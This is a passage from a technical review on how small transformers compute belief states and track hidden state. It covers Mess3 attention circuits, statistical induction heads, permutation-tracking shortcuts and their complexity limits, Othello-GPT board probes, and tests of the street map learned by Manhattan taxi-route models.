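In the network trained on this version of Mess3, the attention weights hardly depended on the tokens and fell off with distance at close to the predicted rate of 0.55 per step. After the linear map that returns them to the residual stream, the value vectors formed three clusters, one for each token, at the corners of a triangle. The sums of these vectors for all possible contexts formed a fractal that closely matched the one the constrained update predicts and was visibly different from the fractal of exact beliefs.

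Attention weights must add up to one, but the weights 1, 0.55, 0.303 and so on add up to 2.22 in a long context. The network can compensate with longer value vectors. With attention weights of 45%, 25%, 14% and so on, value vectors 2.22 times as long as the corrections give the right sum. Attention then supplies the whole correction for the current token, so the token's starting vector doesn't need to add anything in the plane of the triangle. The starting vectors in the trained network did lie near the centre of the triangle. The theory also correctly predicted that the value vector at the first position would be shorter than the others, because the second position attends to it unusually strongly.

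One prediction failed at the first two positions, where the starting vectors pointed in the opposite direction, and the researchers don't know why.

The researchers found the triangle and the fractal with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which activations vary most. Unlike a probe, it is not fitted to the true beliefs. They also directly examined the attention weights and value vectors that the network computes with. The match was not perfect. A belief over three states has only two free numbers, but two directions accounted for only 89% of the variation after attention, and a third raised this to 99%.

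The formula fits well only for $\alpha$ between about 0.2 and 0.6. The paper leaves the reason open, but a possible reason is that the sum isn't always a valid probability distribution. With $x = 0.15$, it is valid for every context only if $\alpha$ is between about 0.18 and 0.63, and outside that range some contexts give negative probabilities. With the settings of the original Mess3 experiment ($x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$), two As in a row already give the first state a "probability" of 1.29. Adding up corrections works when each token carries weak evidence that soon goes out of date, but it works badly when the evidence is strong and the state changes slowly, because the tokens then largely repeat one another.

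### From the sum to the belief

The MLP turns the sum at each position into something close to the exact belief. The paper describes this step as a smooth warping that stretches some regions of the fractal and compresses others while keeping distinct regions apart. The resulting activations match the geometry of the exact beliefs. The paper doesn't work out how the MLP computes the warping, so this step is much less well understood than the attention step.

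Any good predictor of Mess3 must form something like the final geometry, because the next-token probabilities determine the belief. The training loss does not determine the intermediate geometry, so its agreement with the theory is more informative.

The warping can't be exact if the MLP receives only the sum. Consider the ten-token contexts 1111111110 and 0000101001, again with $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. Their additive sums both round to (0.438, 0.524, 0.038) and differ by less than 0.0001 in every entry, but the exact beliefs are (0.429, 0.429, 0.143) for the first context and (0.378, 0.477, 0.146) for the second. A smooth function of the sum has to give both contexts nearly the same belief. A real network could still distinguish them, for example by storing the latest token in a direction outside the triangle's plane. But such near-collisions make it easier to see why Farrugia-Roberts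 expects long training to end at an approximation of the Bayesian beliefs rather than the exact ones.

### Eigenvalues and extra heads

The factor 0.55 is an eigenvalue of $T$, a number by which the matrix scales certain vectors without changing their direction. Every transition matrix has the eigenvalue 1, whose eigenvector is the stationary distribution. For Mess3, the only other eigenvalue is $1-3x$, so all evidence fades at the same rate and one attention head with one decay curve is enough.

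If $x$ is greater than 1/3, the eigenvalue is negative. With $x = 0.5$, the process always leaves its current state, and the eigenvalue is −0.5. If $\alpha$ is again 0.6, a single 0 token gives state 0 a probability of 0.6 immediately, 0.2 after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three. The same token is therefore evidence for state 0 at even distances and against it at odd ones. A single head can't reproduce this alternation, because attention weights are never negative and every later position reads the same value vector.

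Two heads can do this if one attends to tokens at even distances and the other attends to tokens at odd distances, with value vectors that point the opposite way. The networks trained with two heads learned this solution, and their predictions were close to the best possible in all the versions tested. Networks with one head represented the belief geometry incompletely and predicted worse.

For a general process, the constrained update splits into one term per eigenvalue, and each term fades at its own rate:

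$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\; \sum_{\lambda \neq 1} \lambda^{d-s}\, p_{z_s} T_\lambda,$$

where $T_\lambda$ picks out the part of the belief that belongs to the eigenvalue $\lambda$. (This form requires that such parts together make up the whole belief, which is true of most transition matrices.) A process with several eigenvalues may therefore need several heads with different decay curves. The paper tested only the Mess3 family, however, and notes that the exact correspondence between its equations and the heads breaks down when the first layer has many of them.

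The scheme can't work for every process. In RRXOR, where every third bit is the XOR of the two before it, a single bit on its own gives no information about which state the process will be in one step later. Every correction in the sum is therefore zero, except the one for the latest token. The evidence is all in combinations of bits, so a network has to combine several tokens before it can infer anything from them. This fits with the earlier finding that a transformer's RRXOR beliefs were spread over several layers.

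The published version of the paper extends the analysis to deeper networks, where later layers refine the first layer's result. But the detailed evidence comes from one family of three-state processes and from networks far smaller than any language model. Unlike real text, where most sequences of words never occur, Mess3 can produce any sequence of its tokens.

### Lookup as a way of computing a belief

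Teoh and colleagues contrast compact states with attention's "ad-hoc lookups over past tokens". The Mess3 networks compute their beliefs through such lookups. At every position, attention adds up the corrections from the tokens, and the MLP converts the total into a belief. The next position repeats this computation because it has no access to the finished belief, which is in the last layer's output. Changing the belief at one position would therefore not affect the predictions at later positions.

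The network therefore has a compact belief in one vector at each position, but it doesn't compute the next belief from it. A recurrent network could compute the same sum by multiplying the previous sum by 0.55 and adding the new token's correction. Because both methods produce the same sums, a linear probe can detect the belief at a position but not whether the network computed it from the previous belief or from the raw tokens.

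*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* describes a similar circuit as a linear n-gram predictor, which gives every token in a short window a weight for each possible next token and adds these weights up. The transformer had one layer and one head, and was trained on an HMM with three states and three tokens. Attention again concentrated on the most recent tokens. With a window of eight tokens, the network's output weights were almost identical to those of the best linear n-gram predictor. The constrained update is also a weighted sum over recent tokens, so the two descriptions are compatible. The belief account is the stronger claim because it derives the weights from the HMM's transition matrix.

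That stronger claim probably fails for this process. Its hidden state changes slowly, with an eigenvalue of about 0.9, so the constrained update would still give a token six steps back about half its initial weight. But the match with the n-gram predictor stopped improving at a window of about six tokens, which suggests that older tokens had little effect. When successive tokens repeat the same evidence, the weights that predict best have to decay faster than the eigenvalue implies.

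### Heads that count

In the Mess3 networks, attention produces a summary of the hidden state. Attention can also predict the next token without summarizing the wider situation, and the clearest example is the statistical induction head. An ordinary induction head is a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studies a version that uses all earlier occurrences and predicts each token in proportion to how often it followed the current one.

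They generated every training sequence from a new Markov chain, a process in which the next token depends only on the current one. The transition probabilities were random, so a network couldn't memorise them and had to estimate them from each sequence. If token $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times before, and $j$ followed it $c_{ij}$ times, the best estimate with $k$ possible tokens is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}.$$

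In the sequence ABACABA, the three earlier As were followed by B, C and B, so the estimate for the next token is 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for another A.

Two attention layers can do the counting. In the first layer, every position copies the token before it. In the second, the current token is the query and the copied tokens are the keys, so an A attends equally to every position that comes right after an A. Averaging the tokens at those positions gives the frequencies 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. The attention patterns of trained two-layer networks matched this construction, while one-layer networks never learned the task. The two-layer networks first spent a long time predicting from how common each token was in the sequence, then switched quickly to counting pairs.

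Plain averaging leaves out the extra 1 in the formula. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how a transformer can supply it. They studied chains in which the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens. Let $M_s$ be the number of tokens in the current context that match those just before position $s$. In a simplified form with one strength $\beta$ for all matches, the circuit's prediction for token $m$ is

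$$P(m) = \frac{c/|V| + \sum_s e^{\beta M_s}\,\mathbf{1}[x_s = m]}{c + \sum_s e^{\beta M_s}},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of possible tokens and $\mathbf{1}[x_s = m]$ is 1 if the token at $s$ is $m$ and 0 otherwise. When $\beta$ is large, only complete matches count. With a smaller $\beta$, partial matches also contribute, which helps when the full context is too rare to have occurred often. The constant $c$ is available only if a special marker opens every sequence. Attention to that marker works like a fixed number of imaginary observations spread evenly over all tokens, and with the right $c$ the circuit reproduces the formula with the extra 1. Trained networks used both mechanisms where the data made them useful.

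An induction head can thus give the exact Bayesian prediction for the next token without a belief state in its output. For a chain with three tokens, the belief state has to reflect all nine transition counts and the current token, because any of the counts may affect later predictions. After an A, the head collects only the tokens that followed earlier As. It doesn't look up what followed the Bs until a B arrives. The full table of counts is only implicit in the stored tokens. Training might still produce a summary of the table somewhere in the network, but the task doesn't require one.

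### Which data favour which method

The Mess3 networks are trained on sequences that all come from the same process, so they only have to infer its current state from the context. Old evidence about that state goes out of date, so attention can reasonably weight tokens by distance. When each sequence has its own rules, a token from 300 steps ago is as useful for inferring them as a recent one, if it followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Attention then has to select tokens by content.

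Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied cases between these extremes. They generated each training sequence from one chain in a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains over ten tokens. A network can store the chains in its weights and predict from a belief about which one produced the current sequence, or it can ignore the stored chains and count pairs of adjacent tokens.

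Two-layer transformers trained on few chains behaved as if they were retrieving stored chains, and they did badly on new ones. With more than 64 training chains, they did almost as well on new chains as on training chains, as counting would predict. With 128 chains, performance on new chains improved sharply after about 600 training steps and later got worse again, while performance on the training chains did not decline in the same way. Park and colleagues interpret the later decline as a return to retrieval. They identified the methods mainly from the networks' predictions and have only preliminary evidence about the circuits.

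Counting can also help a network identify a source. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that training on a mixture of sources creates a need for induction heads, because earlier tokens reveal which source is active. In their example, one source is about Harry Potter and the other about Willy Wonka. Simplex reports that both transformers and recurrent networks trained on such mixtures show the sudden drop in training loss usually associated with induction heads. Recurrent networks can't look up earlier tokens, so they must have learned to carry the relevant evidence forward.

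## Tracking exact states: permutations and board games

In some processes, the history determines the current state exactly. Someone who has watched every swap in a game with three cups knows where each cup is, so their belief state gives one arrangement a probability of 1. The only difficulty is applying the updates correctly. On Mess3, one-layer networks could add up a separate correction for each token, but with cups the order of the swaps matters. Swapping the first two cups and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, while doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

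A recurrent network can apply one update per token for as long as the sequence runs. A transformer can't do this in a single pass, because each position can use only what earlier positions computed in the layer below. Updating the arrangement one swap at a time therefore takes at least one layer per swap, so a 12-layer transformer can track at most 12 swaps this way. A model that outputs the arrangement after every swap avoids this limit, because it runs through all its layers again for each token it outputs.

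### Eight swaps in three levels

Suppose the cups start as ABC and someone makes eight swaps:

| Swap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places swapped | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Arrangement | BAC | BCA | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | ACB | CAB |

Tracking the arrangement one swap at a time takes eight steps, each needing the result of the one before. But a network can also combine neighbouring swaps without knowing the arrangement they will act on. Swaps 1 and 2 together move every cup one place to the left, with the first cup going round to the end. Swaps 3 and 4 do the same, and so do swaps 7 and 8, while swaps 5 and 6 move every cup one place to the right. None of these four results depends on another, so the network can compute them all at once.

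On the second level, the two moves to the left in the first half amount to one move to the right, and the two moves in the second half cancel. On the third level, a move to the right followed by no change is a move to the right, which turns ABC into CAB, as in the table. Each level doubles the number of swaps covered, so a thousand swaps need ten levels and a million need twenty.

The intermediate results in this tree are changes, such as "one place left", that could apply to any arrangement. A transformer that must produce an answer at every position runs many overlapping trees. After layer $l$, each position holds the combined effect of the last $2^l$ swaps, or of all swaps so far if there have been fewer.

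### Which updates fit into a fixed number of layers

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that the tree works for any process with a finite set of states $Q$ and an update rule $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$, where $\sigma_t$ is the token at step $t$. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence length $T$. The tree needs depth proportional to $\log T$, vectors of size proportional to the number of states, and an MLP of width proportional to the square of that number.

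Many processes have even shallower solutions, whose depth doesn't grow with the sequence. For a light switch, where every token either toggles the light or does nothing, attention can count the toggles in one layer and the MLP can check whether the count is odd. For a memory cell that tokens can overwrite, attention can find the latest write. Krohn and Rhodes proved in the 1960s that the solvable processes, a large class, break down into a cascade of such counters and memory cells. Liu and colleagues use this result to build constant-depth transformers for all of them.

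Three cups are solvable. Number the places 1, 2 and 3, and let $c$ be the sum of the two places in a swap. The swap sends a cup at place $x$ to place $c - x$, counting modulo 3 so that 0 means place 3. For instance, swapping places 1 and 2 gives $c = 3$, which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 1 and 3 to itself. A second swap sends the cup on to $c_2 - c_1 + x$, so after eight swaps it is at

$$x - c_1 + c_2 - c_3 + c_4 - c_5 + c_6 - c_7 + c_8 \pmod 3.$$

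In the example, the values of $c$ are 3, 5, 4, 3, 5, 3, 4 and 3. Their signed sum is −2, which equals 1 modulo 3, so every cup moves one place to the right. Attention can add the signed terms in one layer, and an MLP can take the remainder. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe a more general version for tokens that rearrange all three objects at once, which tracks whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even and counts rotations modulo 3.

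Liu and colleagues also study a walker on a line of cells with a wall at each end. A step into a wall has no effect, so adding up all the steps doesn't give the walker's position. But no step has been blocked since the walker last stood at a wall, so the network can find the exact position by looking up that moment and adding up the steps since then. This takes two layers, however long the line or the sequence.

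Five cups have no such decomposition. Barrington showed in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. This class contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has two inputs and the depth grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. It includes every problem in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth and moderate size whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if their numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the sequence length. Such a transformer, with fixed depth and moderate width, therefore can't track five cups through arbitrarily long sequences unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same.

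State-space models such as Mamba look like an exception, because they pass a state from token to token. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that the usual versions have the same limit as transformers, since their updates are simple enough for a shallow circuit to combine in parallel. Newer recurrent designs have richer updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes one called Gated DeltaNet, whose state is a matrix $S_t$:

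$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}.$$

The network computes the vectors $k_t$ and $v_t$ and the numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the input. Take $\alpha_t = 1$, $v_t = 0$, $\beta_t = 2$ and $k_t = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The matrix in brackets is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which exchanges the two rows of the state, just as a swap exchanges two cups. With $\beta_t = 1$, both rows would become their average and the network could no longer tell them apart. Merrill and colleagues have proved that Gated DeltaNet can track any process with finitely many states if $\beta_t$ may go up to 2.

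The limit for transformers matters little in practice by itself, because it concerns sequences of unbounded length. If each level of the tree takes one or two layers, a 40-layer network is deep enough to track a million swaps of five cups. Lack of depth is therefore probably not why large models lose track after a few hundred updates.

Numerical precision may become a limit sooner. Uniform attention outputs an average, so one extra toggle among a million tokens changes the output by only a millionth, and a network that counts this way needs more precise numbers as the sequence grows. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* reports that, under one common model of rounding, a transformer with a fixed number of bits of precision can handle only the simplest updates at every length, where a variable keeps the first value it receives.

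### Whether the assumption still stands

In 2026, AI systems settled several long-standing questions in complexity theory and refuted some widely believed assumptions. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that by late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Both had also proved Valiant's conjecture, which concerns circuits that add and multiply. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results up to 7 October, includes a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

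None of these results decides whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. In January, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) described the separation as widely believed but unproven, and in November *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* still had to assume it. The limit on transformers therefore still depends on that assumption, as it did when Liu and colleagues published it. Researchers had widely believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis too, so general agreement is now weaker support than it used to be. If the two classes were equal, tracking five cups would have a constant-depth solution, but training might still not find it.

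### Shortcuts found in training

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to predict the state after every token in 100-token sequences from 19 processes. They used at most a million training sequences, far too few for the networks to memorise all possible inputs. For every process, including permutations of five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. More complex processes needed deeper networks. On the walker task, some attention heads picked out the latest contact with a wall, as in the theoretical construction.

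The transformers' errors suggest they had learned to count toggles. In the light-switch training data, half of all tokens were toggles. When the researchers tested the networks with a different share, accuracy fell, and it was lowest for numbers of toggles that had rarely occurred in training. The minimal belief state for this task is a single bit, and a network that stored only that bit wouldn't be affected by the total number of toggles. The transformers apparently computed the total first, so their MLP had to learn separately which totals are even. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, made no mistakes in the same tests.

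The transformers' accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training, while the LSTM's stayed perfect. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped but didn't solve the problem. Letting the transformer write out intermediate states and favour recent tokens solved it. These changes make the transformer work step by step, like a recurrent network.

These networks had the correct state as a training label at every step. Next-token prediction provides much less information about the state, and Liu and colleagues tested two intermediate cases. In the first, the labels revealed only part of the state, such as whether the walker was at a wall. The transformers still reached at least 99.6% accuracy on all five tasks. In the second, each label gave the full state, but many steps had no label. On permutations of five objects, transformers could fail to find a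 good solution when labels were sparse, while the LSTM learned the task at every label frequency tested.

Sparse labels may also explain the poorer results in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*. In its benchmark, StateBench, a network reads a list of updates to several variables and must give their final values, so the full state appears in the training text only at the end. The study trained networks with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000 updates.

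| Kind of update | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| A variable keeps its first value | Fail on much longer sequences | Correct at all lengths |
| A new value replaces the old one | Fail on much longer sequences | Correct at all lengths |
| A variable increases by a given amount, modulo $N$ | Fail on much longer sequences | Correct at all lengths |
| Two variables swap values | Not fully learned even at training lengths | Learned, but fails on much longer sequences |

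Transformers with rotary position encoding, which most current language models use, kept working on sequences up to about ten times the training length, while those without any position encoding failed as soon as sequences were longer than in training. In principle, a transformer can handle the first kind of update at any length, even with fixed precision, but these transformers didn't learn to do so.

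### How language models compose permutations

Li and colleagues looked for the algorithm that trained networks use to track permutations. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models, some pretrained on text and some starting from random weights, on a million sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. As in the main experiments of Liu and colleagues, the models had to give the current arrangement after every token. Li and colleagues considered four candidate algorithms: updating the arrangement one token at a time, computing it in a constant number of layers, combining permutations in a tree, and a mixture that first finds the parity (whether the sequence amounts to an odd or even number of swaps) and then uses a tree for the rest.

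To distinguish these, they ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first permutation. They then copied activations at one layer from the first run into the second, for all positions up to some point, and checked whether the output changed to the first run's answer. In the tree for the example with eight swaps, information about the first swap reaches position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. Copying positions 1 to 3 after the second layer would change nothing, because the final position reads from position 4. With a tree, the number of positions that must be copied to change the output doubles with each layer. With token-by-token updates it would grow by one per layer, and with a constant-depth solution it would jump to the full length at a single layer.

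Some trained models showed the doubling pattern of the tree, and others the pattern of the mixture. Linear probe results were consistent with this. The length of sequence for which a probe could recover the arrangement grew roughly exponentially with layer depth. In models of the mixed type, probes could also read the parity from early layers on. With three objects, knowing only the parity leaves three of the six arrangements possible, and after about the second layer the probe gave the correct one a probability of about a third. These models also had attention heads that concentrated on odd permutations. For three objects, the strongest such head showed this pattern at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the tree-type model exceeded about 3%.

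None of the models updated the arrangement token by token or used the constant-depth solution that exists for three objects. Li and colleagues caution that any model using one of the algorithms would show its patterns, but that the patterns do not prove a model uses it. The evidence against the two rejected algorithms is therefore stronger than the evidence for the details of the other two.

Both types of model were almost perfect up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. In the tree models, the parity and the arrangement went wrong at the same length. In the mixed models, the arrangement failed first, so at some lengths the answer was wrong but still had the right parity. The tree models generally generalized better to longer input. When Li and colleagues trained models on sequences of 25 tokens before moving on to 50, only the tree models could already handle the longer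 sequences.

The algorithm a model learned depended heavily on its starting point. Pythia models tended to learn the tree after pretraining on text and the mixture without it, while GPT-2 models were split about evenly in both cases. Even the order of the training examples could decide which one a model learned. Models learned the tree every time after a short phase of next-token prediction on artificial documents made of permutation tokens grouped into topics. Training on parity first led them to learn the mixture. Models with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy can therefore compute the same state in different ways.

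In a tree, the model computes the arrangement after swap 8 from the arrangement after swap 4 and the combined effect of swaps 5 to 8. It thus reuses earlier states, which the one-layer Mess3 networks could not do, but it reaches back halfway through the sequence instead of to the previous token. Each final vector contains a correct belief state, at least within the training length, because the model was trained on labels that required it. These experiments therefore reveal a lot about how transformers compute a state, but they provide little evidence on whether next-token prediction would lead them to do it.

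### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence from next-token training comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-tile board. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who owns which tile.

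*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. The network received only the names of the tiles, without a board or any rules, and learned to predict legal moves almost without error. If players choose at random among the legal moves, the board and whose turn it is determine the probabilities of all later moves, so they form a belief state. The next-move probabilities alone don't determine the board, because a disc's colour may not affect which moves are legal now but may affect which are legal several moves later. Finding the whole board in the activations would therefore be better evidence of a belief state than finding the beliefs of Mess3.

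The study trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's activations. A small neural network did this accurately, but a linear probe did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe did poorly because of its labels. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a probe for black has to combine ownership with the turn, and no linear map can do that. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe could read the board. A linear probe can miss information that is fully present if the experimenter chooses the wrong coordinates, as with factored beliefs.

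Both studies then edited the network's internal representation of the board. The first adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different board, such as one where a disc had changed colour. The second moved the activations along the probe's direction for a tile. Both edits changed the network's predictions to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network therefore uses the probe directions, unlike those found by the ordinary regression on Mess3. However, the edits were tested only on the legal moves predicted for the current position. A network with a full belief state should also retain the altered disc, so that it affects predictions several moves later.

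### A board made of local rules

A 2024 forum post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, objected that Othello-GPT assembles the board from many narrow rules, each covering a few tiles, rather than using a general procedure to update it. For example, if the latest move was A4, B4 held an opposing disc and C4 held one of the mover's own, a rule might assign B4 to the mover. A programmer would write one rule for trapped lines and apply it everywhere on the board. A network that learns a separate rule for each place needs enough examples of each, and it could get the board wrong in situations that were rare in training.

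*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) provides some support for this, finding that a linear probe could read the board even from a one-layer Othello-GPT. That network can't have followed the game move by move, since it has a single round of attention. It could still compute which tiles are occupied and who first played there, and its MLP could then estimate the most likely colour changes. A probe that reads most tiles correctly is therefore weak evidence that a network tracks the game.

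The theory of shortcuts also implies that, to track the board, Othello-GPT almost has to use some local structure, treating parts of the board more or less separately. Othello games have up to 60 moves and the standard Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it can't apply the moves one after another. It can't use the general tree construction either, because that needs vectors with about as many entries as there are states. With three possibilities for each of 64 tiles, there are up to $3^{64}$ boards, or about $3 \times 10^{30}$, while Othello-GPT's vectors have 512 entries.

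Local rules are also compatible with much of the original claim. The editing experiments show that the network's predictions depend on the board it represents, however it computed that board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still cites Othello-GPT as a network that keeps its representation of a changing world up to date. That description fits the result at each position, but the probes and edits don't show that the network computes the board after move 20 from the board after move 19.

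A large enough collection of local rules would also compute the right board in every position, differing from a general procedure only in length. The objection matters to the extent that the collection has gaps. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a network with gaps might represent that board correctly after one order and incorrectly after another. Accuracy averaged over typical games and all 64 tiles would hardly show these errors. The most informative tiles are those that don't affect the next move, since a network trained to predict next moves has the least reason to get them right. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) cites inductive-bias tests from 2025 in which sequence models tended to group states with the same legal next moves, as we would expect if the models represented the differences between such states most weakly.

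Beckmann and colleagues also cite studies that found internal representations of the environment in transformers trained on chess and on mazes. Most of these studies extend the Othello result to new settings without changing what it implies about belief states. Karvonen's 2024 chess study is an exception because its model learned from games between human players. The moves determine the position of the pieces exactly, but they give only uncertain evidence of the players' skill, which affects the moves that come next. Karvonen could read both the board and an estimate of their skill from the model's activations, so next-token training had produced an exact state and an uncertain belief in the same network.

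## Tests of the learned map: Manhattan taxi routes and planetary orbits

The edits to Othello-GPT's board tested only its predictions of the next move. Researchers can test predictions further ahead without looking inside a network, by comparing what it predicts after different histories. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with transformers that had learned to give taxi directions in Manhattan, and concluded that the transformers had not recovered the street map. Two years later, Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the most accurate of these networks and found a good map.

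### Two routes to the same corner

Each training sequence describes one ride, giving the origin and destination, then a compass direction for every stretch of street, and finally an end marker. The training data doesn't include the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 links between them.

An observer needs only the current intersection and the destination to know which continuations are legal. The destination matters because the ride may end only there. Vafa and colleagues build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s, which defines a machine's states by grouping all histories that allow the same continuations. Causal states are defined the same way, except that the continuations must also have the same probabilities after every history in a group.

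For the compression measure, the researchers take two different partial routes of equal length that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. They sample 30 continuations from the network after one route, then test them after the other. The pair passes only if the network gives every token in all 30 continuations a probability above 1% after the second route. The score is the share of pairs that pass. For random rides, the exact probabilities also depend on how many moves the taxi has made, because rides have a maximum length. Because the two routes are equally long, a perfect predictor would still give the same probabilities after both.

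The distinction measures compare pairs of routes that end in different states, so some continuations are legal after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts after only that route. Precision is the share of continuations the network accepts after only one route that are in fact legal after only that route.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show why the test needs long continuations. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Only a long continuation would reveal that it ignores the board. A model that allowed exactly the legal tokens in every context would have recovered all the rules, but a model that is right in nearly every context may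 have recovered almost none of them.

### Legal turns and impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues made three training sets from records of real taxi rides. The first contains the shortest path between each pickup and drop-off point, with 120 million tokens. The second contains shortest paths under artificial traffic delays, with 1.7 billion tokens. The third contains random walks through the streets, with 4.7 billion tokens. They trained a 12-layer network on the first set and 48-layer networks on the other two.

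The networks were good at their task. They produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of origin and destination, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were in fact the shortest. By the new measures they did much worse:

| Training routes | Top turn is legal | Location read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
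| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route couldn't be drawn without it. The random-walk network's map had streets that ran east but were labeled "northwest", and others that would have to pass above the surrounding blocks. For comparison, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Isolated errors in otherwise correct directions therefore don't explain the network's map. But a network with the right map could also produce a map like this if it tracked its location incorrectly, because it would give directions suited to the wrong place.

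In a further test, the researchers replaced some of the networks' chosen turns with other legal ones, as if the driver had met a roadblock. The share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69% when they replaced a random 1% of turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk network was much more robust. It still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns at random, and 51% of the time when they always substituted the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

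Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". They argued that this made the networks fragile on tasks that differ only slightly from the training task. Two Othello networks differed in a similar way on the same measures. The one trained on random legal games had a compression score of 0.98, while the one trained on tournament games scored 0.00.

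The random-walk network's compression score of 0.50 is better than it sounds. A pair passes only if all 2,100 predictions in its thirty 70-move continuations clear the threshold. If each prediction had an independent 1 in 3,000 chance of falling short, about half of all pairs would fail. The threshold also turns small differences into failures, since a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a contradiction. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.01%, the network's compression score rose to 0.79, and its distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or above. Neither of the shortest-path networks scored well on both compression and distinction at any threshold.

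### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues studied the 48-layer random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the residual stream over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave one direction per intersection. They then located the taxi on new rides by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activation. At layer 18, this method identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

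They also tested whether the network uses these directions. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one of them, they subtracted its direction from the activation at layer 11 and added the direction for the other. The network then predicted the right move for the new location in 93% of 200 test scenes. It never did so without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when they used the directions of random intersections. In a larger test, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94% of intersections. The Mess3 steering experiment edited activations just before the output, whereas an edit at layer 11 is early enough for later layers to act on the changed location, though the test still covers only one move.

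An intersection's direction also encodes the legal moves from it. When Beckmann and colleagues passed these directions through the network's own output layer, they got the complete set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. To find out whether the network also represents where each street leads, they trained one linear probe for each compass direction. Each probe used the activations during a ride to predict which intersection a move in its compass direction would reach, including moves the taxi didn't make. At intersections left out of the fitting, the probes recovered 89.2% of the street connections.

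This figure may slightly overstate what the network knows about streets. The intersection directions also encode latitude and longitude almost perfectly, so a probe could sometimes find the right neighbour from the taxi's location and the direction of travel alone. A different test avoids this problem by having the network itself find the neighbour. The researchers inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct neighbour for 76.6% of streets. This test is less dependable in other networks. In a smaller random-walk network, its score fell late in training while the probes' accuracy kept rising.

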